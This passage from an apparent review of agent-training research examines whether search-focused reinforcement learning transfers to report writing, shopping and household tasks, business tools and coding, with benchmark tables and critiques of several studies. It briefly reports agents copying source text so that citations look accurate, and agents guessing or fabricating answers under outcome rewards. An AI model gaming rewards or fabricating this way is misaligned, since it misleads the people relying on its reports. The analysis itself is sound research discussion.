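| Search-R1-7B | 14.9 | 22.2 | 9.5 | 27.9 | −0.1 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 44.4 | 42.5 | 36.7 | 64.8 | 33.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 50.0 | 46.5 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| *Qwen3-8B in DR Tulu's harness* | | | | | |
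| Untrained | 31.9 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 | 5.9 |
| After SFT | 53.9 | 72.3 | 39.0 | 68.5 | 38.1 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning on reports | 65.6 | 88.3 | 45.4 | 75.7 | 52.8 |

Search-R1 and ASearcher did very badly, far worse than a Qwen3-8B that had search tools but no search training. These scores don't establish negative transfer, because both agents started from the older Qwen2.5-7B, and the table has no score for that model before search training. Tongyi DeepResearch shows that an agent trained mainly on short answers can still write a reasonable report, although its training was far more extensive.

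*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the four parts that are averaged to give the SQAv2 score: coverage of the rubric, relevance of the text, and two measures of citation quality. None of the agents in the upper half of the table produced citations, so they got zero on both citation measures and could score at most 50 overall.

| SQAv2 | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
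|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 9.7 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 |
| DR Tulu-8B (earlier checkpoint) | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Tongyi DeepResearch covered the material as well as DR Tulu did, and its whole deficit on this benchmark comes from missing citations. This benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the 15.6-point gap between their averages. *O-Researcher* (2026) had the same problem and could not score Tongyi's citations because the agent gave no links. Search-R1 has the much more basic problem of covering very little of what the question required, although most of what it wrote was relevant.

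### Why a short-answer reward doesn't teach coverage or citation

In the fragrance question from the first section, the agent earned a reward of 1 by answering "McComb, Mississippi". If a second attempt had given the same answer after checking the birthplace in three sources, and had cited them outside its final answer, it would have received the same reward and the same advantage, so training would not have favored it. If the citations had been inside the final answer, exact matching would have failed and the reward would have been 0. A more flexible judge, like the language model that graded DeepMiner's answers, would accept the citations but give no extra reward for them.

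A question with one correct answer also gives the agent no reason to cover what else the reader might need to know. If the answer is a birthplace, for example, the agent does best to stop once it has found it. But to write a report, it has to choose which parts of the topic matter, keep searching after the first useful result and deal with sources that disagree.

The citation results in *BrowseComp-Plus* fit this explanation. Search-R1's answers contained no citations, so Chen and colleagues left it out of their citation analysis. Qwen3-32B, which was equally accurate, cited documents in 90% of its answers, though only 20% of the citations pointed to labeled evidence. However, Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for citations and gave Search-R1 the prompt from its own training, so the comparison doesn't show whether Search-R1 could have cited its sources if asked.

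Shao and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning experiments are better controlled. They fine-tuned the same model on GPT-5's trajectories for short questions alone, for long ones alone, and for both. Compared with training on both, training on short questions alone substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark, while training on long ones alone hurt short answers but hardly affected reports. They conclude that short-form supervision "does not reliably transfer" to open-ended research. These experiments tested imitation, and the same experiment has not yet been done with reinforcement learning on short answers.

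The missing skills may be fairly easy to add, however. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, the 32-billion-parameter agent WebThinker averaged 28.9 in its normal mode and 50.2 with its developers' report-writing pipeline, using the same weights. Zhu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average on three report benchmarks from 40.6 to 60.8 by fine-tuning it on 200 examples, which took about three GPU-hours. Much of a low report score may therefore come from habits of format and length that are easy to change. Similarly, a planner got Pham-Dinh and colleagues' agent to use actions it had already practiced.

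*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports more favorable results on DeepResearch Bench and presents them as evidence of generalization beyond question answering. Its agent scored 43.6 for report quality, compared with 42.2 for the best baseline, and its citations were clearly more accurate (32.3% against 23.8%). The difference in quality is small, and the citation result counts as transfer only if training did not already reward citing sources.

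### Rewarding reports with rubrics

A report has no reference answer to match. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) points out that a report can succeed in some respects and fail in others, such as coverage, citations and the handling of contradictions, so a single reliable check rarely exists. Shao and colleagues instead turn the rubric into the reward. A judge model gives each criterion k a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is

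sum of (weight of k × score of k) ÷ sum of the positive weights

Here is how this would work for three reports on whether subsidies for electric bicycles reduce driving (the criteria and scores are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | One-line answer | Fuller report | Fuller report with copied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how much less recipients drove | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares at least two programs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
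| Considers people who would have bought one anyway | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies long passages from its sources | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.50** | **0.88** | **0.63** |

An outcome reward would score all three as equally correct. The rubric scores the fuller report higher than the one-line answer, so training encourages the extra searches used to write it.

The quality of this signal depends on the criteria. For each question, Shao and colleagues search the web and have a language model write criteria based on the results. At each training step, the model is given several of the agent's attempts and adds positive criteria for useful things found in only some attempts and negative ones for bad habits. One actual example of a bad habit is copying source text, which can make an agent's citations look accurate. They drop criteria on which all attempts score the same, because these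 can't produce any advantage in GRPO. The agent also receives smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

Zhu and colleagues work in the opposite direction and fix the criteria before training:

1. They pick a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and retrieve documents about it.
2. A language model splits the topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps only those that the retrieved documents can answer.
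3. From the narrowest questions, the model writes both the research task and its criteria, about seven per task.
4. A second model checks that the criteria match the task and the evidence.

This order is meant to limit the reward to what the task requires and the documents support. The rubric makes up half of the total reward, with 20% each for format and citations and 10% for using the search tools.

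Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics directly by altering a few facts in 750 reports and checking whether the original scored higher than the altered version. The original scored higher 93.9% of the time with their rubrics and 86.8% of the time with rubrics written from the question and search results. They also trained agents on the same tasks with different rubrics. The agents averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks with their rubrics, 63.3 with search-based rubrics and 64.8 with rubrics written without any search. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, however, search-based rubrics did slightly better than those written without search (56.7 against 55.6 on four benchmarks). Differences of one or two points between kinds of rubric probably depend on the set-up or on chance.

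The clearer advantage of fixed rubrics is that training takes less compute. Zhu and colleagues' agent averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks after about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, while a DR Tulu checkpoint averaged 68.2 after 9,700. DR Tulu's final version averages 69.8 after 27,000 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues' agent also trained entirely on local document collections and was tested with live web search, which is further evidence that agents can handle a new search engine.

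Both methods reduce a report to one number, which can hide trade-offs. *DRBench Pro* (2026) gives separate scores for how many parts of a topic a report covers and how deeply it covers each one, and finds that 16 agents rank quite differently on the two. An agent rewarded with a single number could therefore improve its reward by covering more parts while explaining each less well.

Training on reports also seems to help with short answers. Shao and colleagues used only long-form tasks in reinforcement learning, yet average accuracy on three short-answer benchmarks rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of the improvement came from WebWalkerQA (31.9% to 39.0%). Accuracy barely changed on SimpleQA, whose questions can often be answered with a single good search. The agent had already seen short-answer questions during SFT, so it did not have to learn on its own when to answer briefly.

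## Shopping, household and game tasks

A simulated shop has a search box, but the task is to buy the right product, and most household and game environments have no search tool. In March 2026, Xi and colleagues published the most direct test of whether search training helps in these environments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, and tested each trained model in that environment and four others. They also tested the untrained models in all five as a baseline.

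The paper's abstract originally described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than transfer within one environment. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, instead calls it "unstable", which fits the results better.

### The five environments

| Environment | Task | Actions | Turn limit in training | Training tasks | Test tasks |
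|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Answer a question | Search, answer | 5 | 4,000 | 400 |
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a description | Search, click | 10 | 3,930 | 200 |
| TextCraft | Craft a Minecraft item from given recipes | Get, craft, check inventory | 15 | 444 | 100 |
| ALFWorld | Find household objects, change them and put them somewhere | 13, such as open, take, heat and clean | 30 | 2,420 | 200 |
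| BabyAI | Reach or move an object in a grid of rooms | 10, such as turn left and pick up | 10 | 810 | 90 |

In testing, every agent had up to 20 turns in each environment, four times as many as the search-trained agents had in training.

SearchQA is probably very close to the Search-R1 set-up. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training software, whose search environment takes 400 test questions from the same seven datasets as Search-R1. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an environment also called SearchQA. It too lists 400 test questions from those datasets, and it uses E5 to search the 2018 Wikipedia copy.

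The other environments require different kinds of planning. In TextCraft, which *ADaPT* (2023) introduced, the agent may have to craft an item's ingredients before the item itself. BabyAI describes what is in view and lists the valid actions at every step. ALFWorld requires exact commands.

Each agent made eight attempts at every test task, and the reported score is the average. SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld give each attempt either 1 or 0, and SearchQA accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. WebShop and BabyAI also give partial credit, so their scores seem to be average rewards and not success rates. (A success rate over WebShop's 1,600 attempts would have to be a multiple of 0.0625, and the untrained 7B model's 28.59 isn't one.)

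### Gains and losses after search training

The table shows Xi and colleagues' results from training on SearchQA alone. "Direct training" means training in the test environment, and the gain from it is the denominator of the transfer ratio.

| Test environment | 7B untrained | 7B after search training | 7B after direct training | Change, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Change, 3B | Ratio, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
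| WebShop | 28.59 | 47.07 | 86.50 | +18.48 | 0.32 | +7.67 | 0.11 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 35.25 | 80.88 | +1.62 | 0.03 | +8.25 | 0.14 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 16.75 | 92.00 | −9.81 | −0.15 | −1.06 | −0.01 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 80.33 | 88.79 | +13.33 | 0.61 | +3.89 | 0.16 |

The average held-out change is 5.91 points for the 7B model and 4.69 for the 3B model. (The paper also prints an overall 3B average of 4.56, which includes SearchQA itself, but its individual scores give 7.37.)

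The 7B model's average gain of 5.91 points is not close to its change in any single environment. The model improved a lot in two environments, hardly changed in TextCraft, and got much worse in ALFWorld. Its successful attempts in ALFWorld fell by over a third, from 425 to 268 out of 1,600, though the average alone would suggest a slight improvement. The average also depends on which environments are in the test, and would be 1.7 points without WebShop.

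The tasks rank differently by ratio than by points gained. Search training added the most points on WebShop, but only about a third of the 58 points that direct training added there. It added fewer points on BabyAI, but the ratio is 0.61 because the untrained model already scored 67 and direct training added only 22.

The 3B model's scores changed less, with small gains in three environments and almost no change in ALFWorld. Its low starting score of 13.19 in ALFWorld can't fully explain why search training did so little harm there, because training on BabyAI lowered that score to 4.50.

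Much more of the gain from training transfers when only the difficulty changes. Xi and colleagues also split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. Training the 7B model on easy search questions raised its score on hard ones by 10.7 points, which is 0.64 of the 16.6-point gain from training on hard ones. In WebShop, the ratio is 0.94.

### Which gains depend on searching

Some of these gains might come from any training with many turns of action and feedback. The other agents in the experiment serve as a control, because they had the same kind of training without SearchQA's questions. These are their changes in points, leaving out each agent's own training environment:

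| Model | Trained in | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | WebShop | – | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +2.1 |
| 7B | TextCraft | +9.7 | – | +4.9 | +11.0 | +1.0 |
| 7B | ALFWorld | +5.7 | +2.5 | – | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| 7B | BabyAI | −18.3 | +5.6 | +1.6 | – | −1.8 |
| 3B | WebShop | – | +4.0 | +9.9 | +9.1 | +2.2 |
| 3B | TextCraft | −0.8 | – | −2.2 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
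| 3B | ALFWorld | +6.6 | +10.4 | – | +2.9 | −0.2 |
| 3B | BabyAI | +13.1 | +2.3 | −8.7 | – | −1.0 |

BabyAI has the highest transfer ratio after search training, but the gain has little to do with searching. Every kind of training improved the 7B model in BabyAI, and training on WebShop or TextCraft helped almost as much as training on SearchQA. Xi and colleagues say skills transfer easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these tasks depend less on background knowledge. A simpler possibility is that all the agents learned to write one valid action per turn and respond to the result. Counting invalid actions before and after training would show how much of the gain this explains.

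The WebShop gain is better evidence of a search skill, at least for the 7B model. Search training added 18.5 points to that model's score, nearly twice as much as training on TextCraft, the next best environment. This suggests that perhaps half the gain is specific to search. With the 3B model, however, search training added only 7.7 points, while training on BabyAI, which has nothing to search, added 13.1.

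In TextCraft and ALFWorld, search training was the worst of the four options for the 7B model. Practice in almost any other environment would have been a better choice than question answering for an agent meant to work in those two.

### Searching a shop

Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop gain to the similarity between the two environments, which both involve searching. In their example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search box and gets many irrelevant products. It then struggles to keep track of the requirements and find the important details in the long product pages, and it chooses an item from the wrong category. Given the same task, the search-trained agent searches for the key details, extracts the relevant information from the results and selects the correct item.

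This would help with an instruction like "buy waterproof hiking boots for men, size 10, in brown, for under 80 dollars" (an invented example). The agent may be able to select the size and color on the product page, and it can check the price against the limit. A query like "men's waterproof hiking boots" leaves these details out and is more likely to find the right product than one that includes them. The agent then has to remember the size, color and price limit while it reads the results. Multi-hop questions are similar, because the agent has to search for one fact at a time while keeping the rest of the question in mind.

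But this is a single example, and Zhao and colleagues found that training with a plain outcome reward didn't make an agent's queries find more of the evidence in Wikipedia. Both findings could be true, because the untrained model's queries may have been reasonable on Wikipedia but poor in the shop, where it tended to paste in the instruction. Most of the gain may also come from reading results better. Xi and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by checking how often the right product appeared in the search results before and after training.

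Partial credit makes the size of the gain harder to interpret. *TSRL* (2026) also trained a Qwen2.5-7B model in ALFWorld and tested it in WebShop. That agent had an average score of 22.0 but completed only 2.8% of purchases successfully, so an agent can score in the twenties on WebShop and still fail almost every time. The success rate would show whether the rise from 28.59 to 47.07 came from many more correct purchases or from many more products that meet only some of the requirements.

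### Why household tasks got worse

Xi and colleagues attribute the poor results in ALFWorld to its strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. An agent that writes a slightly wrong command gets only a response that nothing happened, which doesn't show whether the object was missing, the name was wrong or the action was impossible.

In a 2026 student project at Stanford, Liu and Sjoqvist recorded an example in which an agent trained in BabyAI had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. The agent went to the fridge, found no apple and picked up a potato. By turn 26 it was repeatedly trying to put the potato in the microwave or cool it, and each attempt returned "Nothing happens." It also tried to use "refrigerator 1", although the object's name in the environment was "fridge 1".

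Strict checks and sparse feedback help explain why ALFWorld is difficult, but they don't explain why search training made the agent worse, since the untrained model faced the same checks. They don't distinguish ALFWorld from TextCraft either. Xi and colleagues list five properties of each environment:

- whether rewards are dense
- whether action checks are strict
- whether the agent gets a list of valid actions at each step
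- whether the task requires world knowledge
- whether observations are structured

ALFWorld and TextCraft are the same on all five, yet performance on TextCraft improved after every kind of training at both model sizes. Liu and colleagues look instead at how much information an environment's states contain and how complex the required planning is.

One possible explanation is that a habit that works in search hurts the agent in ALFWorld. A search engine accepts any query and always returns something, so it makes sense to try different words after a poor result. In ALFWorld, different words for the same object only produce another invalid command. Another possible explanation is that the agent trained with a limit of five turns, while a household task can require it to look in several places, pick something up, heat it and carry it somewhere else. Both are guesses, because the published case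 studies don't include a search-trained agent in ALFWorld. Many invalid commands in the failed attempts would support the first explanation, while valid moves that end with the agent giving up or losing track of the task would support the second.

### Other training barely improves search

The last column of the table of other agents shows transfer in the reverse direction, from the other four environments to SearchQA. Scores changed by −1.8 to +2.2 points, and the average change was just below zero at both model sizes. Even training in WebShop, the most similar environment, added only about 2 points.

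For the 7B model, search training added 18 points in WebShop, while WebShop training added only 2 in SearchQA, partly because SearchQA had less room for improvement. Direct training added only 14.9 points in SearchQA, compared with 57.9 in WebShop. The transfer ratio, which divides the gain from training on the other task by the gain from direct training, was 0.14 from WebShop to SearchQA and 0.32 from search to WebShop. For the 3B model, the two ratios were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.11. The raw point gains therefore exaggerate the difference between the two directions.

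Exact matching may also hide some improvement. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, tested various models on the seven Search-R1 question sets with the same search engine, four turns and exact matching. GPT-5.6 averaged 25.4%, slightly below the far less capable Qwen2.5-3B, which averaged 26.0% untrained and 35.6% after reinforcement learning on these kinds of questions. Bian and colleagues say the scores measure fit to the protocol rather than general capability. An agent trained on shopping or household tasks never learns to give the short answers that exact matching accepts, so it could search somewhat better without scoring higher. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem in its tests by having another language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference.

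Still, at least some of the failure is in the searching. Xi and colleagues show an agent trained in ALFWorld and one trained on SearchQA attempting the same question. Both fail at first. The SearchQA agent then makes its queries more specific until it finds what it needs, while the ALFWorld agent repeats nearly the same search, gets the same results and never recovers. Agents seem to learn to retry with a better query from search training rather than from practice at acting in general.

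### Did the agents learn to check?

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts into eight categories, two of which directly concern checking. "Confirmation bias" covers agents that are confident they have the answer or have finished a key step and don't verify it, or that force other clues to fit. "Guessing or fabrication" covers agents that rely on memory or unsupported guesses when they could have used a tool.

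Confirmation bias accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. In SearchQA, guessing or fabrication accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained on SearchQA and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere, so search training evidently did not reduce the share of failures due to guessing.

These are shares of failures, and agents trained on SearchQA fail less often. If the shares hold for the 7B models, failed guesses make up about 13% of all attempts by the search-trained agent (0.54 × 23.8%) and 15% of attempts by the others (0.69 × 21.2%). The difference is at most a small improvement. These figures also leave out correct guesses, which the analysis counts as successes and which exact matching rewards.

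Xi and colleagues conclude that agents become overconfident after training, but the categories can't establish this because they compare only trained agents, in familiar and unfamiliar environments. The untrained model may have been just as overconfident. Still, the categories give no sign that training taught the agents to verify their work, and agents with a general habit of checking should have had fewer failures of this kind. This agrees with the earlier evidence that outcome rewards encourage guessing and don't increase visible checking.

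Another kind of shopping failure, "state or memory inconsistency", includes forgetting earlier results and repeating finished steps. It made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. The second figure combines several training environments, so it may not describe the search-trained agent well, but it suggests that an agent can know how to search a shop and still lose track of what it has found.

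### How far to trust the numbers

Xi and colleagues don't report repeating any training run with a different random seed. The eight attempts per task reduce random variation in testing, but not between training runs. As a rough guide, *TAPO* (2026) reports success rates after GRPO training in WebShop and ALFWorld with margins of 3.6 to 5.2 points. If held-out scores vary about as much, the search-trained agent's 1.6-point gain in TextCraft and all the changes in SearchQA could easily be noise. The changes in WebShop and ALFWorld are probably too large to be noise.

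Other runs by Xi and colleagues partly replicate these two results. In these runs, 7B agents received search training after training in another environment. ALFWorld scores fell by between 4 and 12 points in all three runs where the agent hadn't already trained on ALFWorld. WebShop scores rose in all three runs where the agent hadn't already trained on WebShop, though by less than a point in one.

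The choice of which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test adds more uncertainty. Bian and colleagues saved 100 checkpoints from a single search-training run of a 3B model. The last one solved 2,808 validation questions, while 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. Checkpoints from the same run can therefore succeed on quite different questions, and their held-out scores may differ too.

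Training on BabyAI raised the 3B model's WebShop score by 13.1 points and lowered the 7B model's by 18.3. Xi and colleagues say the 7B model's score fell because it came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and did poorly without it. But the 3B model trained with the same list and improved, which is the best reason to be cautious about explanations of such results.

Liu and Sjoqvist tested this explanation by training 3B models in BabyAI with and without the list. Both gained about 5 points in BabyAI, and neither changed in ALFWorld. When the list was removed during testing, the model that had trained with it lost 4.8 points, while the untrained model lost 8.5, so training had not made the model more dependent on the list.

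This counts against the explanation but isn't conclusive. Liu and Sjoqvist used one training run per version and didn't test WebShop or a 7B model, where the large drop occurred. Their untrained model also scored only 27.3% in BabyAI and 1.3% in ALFWorld, so its ALFWorld score had almost no room to fall. The same model scored 61.8% and 13.2% in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

All these results come from small models from one family released in 2024, trained with a single algorithm and mostly default settings. The environments are also simple by current standards. In *AgentGym-RL*, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 93% in TextCraft and 94% in BabyAI without special training. A stronger model would have little room to improve in these games, so testing whether search training helps it requires harder tasks.

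## Business tools, office work and coding

Business software, office work and coding are harder tests of transfer than a simulated shop or household. The tasks often require the agent to change something, such as a customer's booking or a broken program, and can take dozens of steps. Two developers have reported opposite results on whether search training helps with such work.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports no gain on three benchmarks from reinforcement learning that used only search and code environments. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier release trained this way, did no better than DeepSeek-V3.2-SFT, a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The benchmarks were MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which are two of the MCP benchmarks, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also act on the system. Scores rose substantially on all three when DeepSeek trained the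 SFT checkpoint on general tasks that an AI agent had written. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact scores.

The positive result comes from the conclusion of *Iris*. Its developers used their search data in other training, and also used their search-trained models as teachers. They report that both improved performance on the tool-calling benchmarks BFCL and τ-bench and the office benchmarks OfficeQA and APEX, none of which they had targeted, but they give no scores. They suggest that search is an "atomic capability", useful wherever an agent has to act on incomplete information.

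### Whether the two results conflict

DeepSeek's comparison is weaker evidence against search training than it appears, because V3.2-Exp is a separate model, not V3.2-SFT with search and code training added. The right baseline would be V3.2-Exp's own checkpoint before reinforcement learning. If, hypothetically, that checkpoint scored 50 on τ²-bench, search and code training raised it to 60, and V3.2-SFT also scored 60, the comparison would show no improvement despite a ten-point gain.

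V3.2-SFT may also have been a strong baseline. DeepSeek first trains specialist models in six fields, including search, coding and general agent tasks, then uses them to write training data for the main model. V3.2-SFT had therefore probably already been trained to imitate a specialist in the kind of work the benchmarks test.

Finally, V3.2-Exp's training mixed search with code, and the same reinforcement learning stage also covered reasoning and human preferences, so a loss from something else could have canceled out a benefit from search. The result shows that a great deal of search and code practice didn't put a strong model ahead on business tools, but it doesn't isolate the effect of search.

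*Iris* does not isolate the effect of search training, because its student model learned from its teachers through on-policy distillation. In this method, the student makes its own attempts, and training moves its choice of each next token toward the teacher's. The student can pick up anything the teacher does better, including skills the teacher had before it learned to search. To credit search training, the developers would have to repeat the distillation with a version of the same teacher from before that training and compare the two students.

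On-policy training may itself help skills transfer. In experiments with mathematics data, Huan and colleagues identify it as the main cause of transfer to other fields, whether the training signal comes from rewards or from a teacher. This finding makes the *Iris* report more believable, but it is also a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning on search questions would have the same effect.

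The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different training methods and almost entirely different tests. Only τ-bench and τ²-bench nearly overlap. BFCL depends heavily on writing correct function calls. Search training could improve that skill without making an agent any better at the longer tasks in MCP-Mark.

### What DeepSeek's general tasks involve

The general tasks make up only 4,417 of about 85,000 agent tasks in the full DeepSeek-V3.2 training set, compared with 50,275 for search and 24,667 for coding. They are spread over 1,827 environments, or between two and three tasks each. An AI agent built them as follows, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

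1. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collects data from the internet and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for that category, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves it and another that checks the solution. The solving program may call the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, which guarantees that the tools are sufficient. If the check fails, the agent revises the programs.
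4. It makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.
5. DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning on the results and keeps the tasks that its model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals may cost at most 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper.

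An agent has to send queries here too, for example to find a city's restaurants. These queries are easy, and the hard part is making choices that satisfy all the conditions together. Changing the hotel can change which lunch options are allowed, so the agent may have to revise a plan that looked finished. Multi-hop questions give little practice at this, because the agent is done once it has found the last fact. Search training may have added little to DeepSeek's results, and if so, this could be the reason.

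On a sample of 50 general tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time with one attempt and 26% with four, while GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time with one. The tasks were hard for V3.2-Exp, but without a score from before its search and code training, it is unclear whether that training helped.

The finished DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained on all the kinds of task. In MCP-Mark, it often rechecked its own work until it exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens, especially in tasks with GitHub or a web browser. Most of the agents described earlier checked too little, but DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have carried a habit of checking over to unfamiliar tools and lost points by checking too much.

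### A search stage after general and coding stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training sequence that comes close to the experiment one would want. A team at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. After SFT and three stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, short programs and following instructions, the model trained on general tool use, then coding, then search. The last stage rewarded responses that a model of human preferences scored highly.

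The table gives scores in percent. MCP-Atlas consists of tasks on 36 real MCP servers, and Seal-0 consists of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results.

| Checkpoint | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench retail | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | BrowseComp | Seal-0 | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 35.0 | 74.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
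| After general tool use | 42.8 | 83.8 | 38.8 | 65.6 | – | – | – |
| After coding | – | – | 40.2 | 67.8 | 34.2 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| After search | – | – | – | – | 37.2 | 54.0 | 51.1 |
| Final model | 45.3 | 85.3 | 42.7 | 65.6 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 51.1 |

The general tool-use stage supports DeepSeek's finding about synthetic tasks, this time with a proper before-and-after comparison. It used about 2,000 tasks in artificial environments, each with its own database and tools, and rewarded the agent only if the database ended up in the right state. It raised scores by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on τ²-bench retail.

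The search stage used about 2,200 questions and added between 3.0 and 5.4 points on the search benchmarks. For its effect on other work, the table would need scores for the first four benchmarks immediately before and after that stage. It has none, and the final scores can't replace them:

- **Terminal-Bench** rose by 2.5 points after the coding stage, or about two of its 89 tasks. Both the search stage and the preference stage came in between.
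- **SWE-bench Verified** fell by 2.2 points over the same two stages, which is 11 of its 500 tasks.
- **MCP-Atlas** rose by 2.5 points, but over three stages: coding, search and preferences.
- **τ²-bench retail** appears to have risen by 1.5 points, but a different model played the customer in the final test. An earlier Rufus-Air checkpoint scored 84.6 with the old customer and 86.6 with the new one, so the change of customer could account for the whole rise.

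Chang and colleagues decline to attribute these differences to any single stage, but the scores suggest a rough limit on how much the search stage affected coding. The preference stage hardly changed BrowseComp or HLE-Verified. If it also had little effect on coding, the search stage moved the two coding benchmarks by only two or three points, one up and one down. That isn't strong evidence against transfer, because the search stage improved search itself so little that large gains elsewhere were unlikely.

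### What the search stage changed

The search records show which habits the agent might have carried over to other tasks. In this table, a "round" is a turn with at least one tool call, and all figures are per-attempt averages. GLM-4.5-Air is the developer's own trained version of the same base model.

| Benchmark | Model | Searches | Pages opened | Rounds when correct | Rounds when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
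| BrowseComp | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6 | 7.3 | 32.9 | 61.6 |
| | Before search stage | 47.6 | 22.1 | 42.8 | 85.1 |
| | After search stage | 51.9 | 22.2 | 42.5 | 92.0 |
| Seal-0 | GLM-4.5-Air | 11.3 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| | Before search stage | 15.3 | 15.5 | 26.9 | 36.3 |
| | After search stage | 13.8 | 14.9 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| HLE-Verified | GLM-4.5-Air | 13.5 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| | Before search stage | 18.1 | 12.5 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
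| | After search stage | 14.4 | 11.0 | 25.6 | 32.0 |

The largest difference is that Rufus-Air opens two to three times as many pages as GLM-4.5-Air, which mostly relies on the short extracts in the search results. But Rufus-Air already did this before its search stage. Practice with general tools and code may have taught it to read its sources. It may also have copied the habit from the SFT data, which included thousands of recorded searches by other agents. GLM-4.5-Air isn't an earlier stage of Rufus-Air, so comparing the two can't show where the habit came from.

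The search stage made smaller adjustments. On Seal-0 and HLE-Verified, the agent searched less and answered more questions correctly. On BrowseComp, it searched more. Wrong attempts grew from 85 rounds to 92, while correct ones stayed the same length. Attempts that ended within 25 rounds were correct 88% of the time, compared with less than 30% for those that took more than 50.

Chang and colleagues saw more encouraging results over the training stage, as the number of attempts with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 to 133 and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%. The agent apparently learned to use long searches more effectively on its training questions. The BrowseComp averages show less sign of this, and the analysis doesn't cover coding or office tasks, where the same persistence might appear as repeated commands or repairs.

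### Does coding practice help with search?

Training agents on other work, such as coding, and then testing them on search provides a control. If coding practice improves search about as much as search practice improves other work, the shared gain may have little to do with search. Agents could instead be getting better at long tasks with tools in general, for example by writing valid calls, remembering the goal and not stopping too early.

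*SKYRL-AGENT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on 4,500 software tasks and tested it on three other kinds of work. The last column shows the gains as numbers of tasks.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Additional tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software, as in training) | 24.4 | 39.4 | 75 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench | 13.75 | 16.25 | 2 of 80 |
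| BrowseComp-Plus | 18.1 | 19.4 | about 11 of 830 |
| WebArena | 15.8 | 17.0 | about 10 of 812 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the agent "generalizes effectively", which is too strong for gains of this size. They report no margins of error. On BrowseComp-Plus, the gain is only 1.3 points, while the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points if the two runs were independent. All three scores did go up, which is encouraging. Xi and colleagues' agents also changed very little on search after training on other tasks.

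The set-up mattered far more than the training. In Cao and colleagues' harness, the untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 3.7 turns and scored 18.1%. It scored 7.7 points lower in the BrowseComp-Plus test described earlier, which used the same retriever. That difference is about six times the gain from coding practice.

Coding practice also involves some searching. Cao and colleagues noticed that models looking for a bug tend to page through files and seldom improve a query that fails, so they gave the agent a code search tool that followed each result with hints about what to look for next. Over training, the agent's searches per task rose from three to four. On BrowseComp-Plus, it then took 4.6 turns per question, almost one more than before training. The habit of searching more seems to have carried over from code to documents, but it hardly improved the answers.

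Coding practice added very little to search in this experiment. None of DeepSeek, *Iris* or *Rufus-Air* reports a figure for how much search training alone adds to coding.

### Transfer within coding

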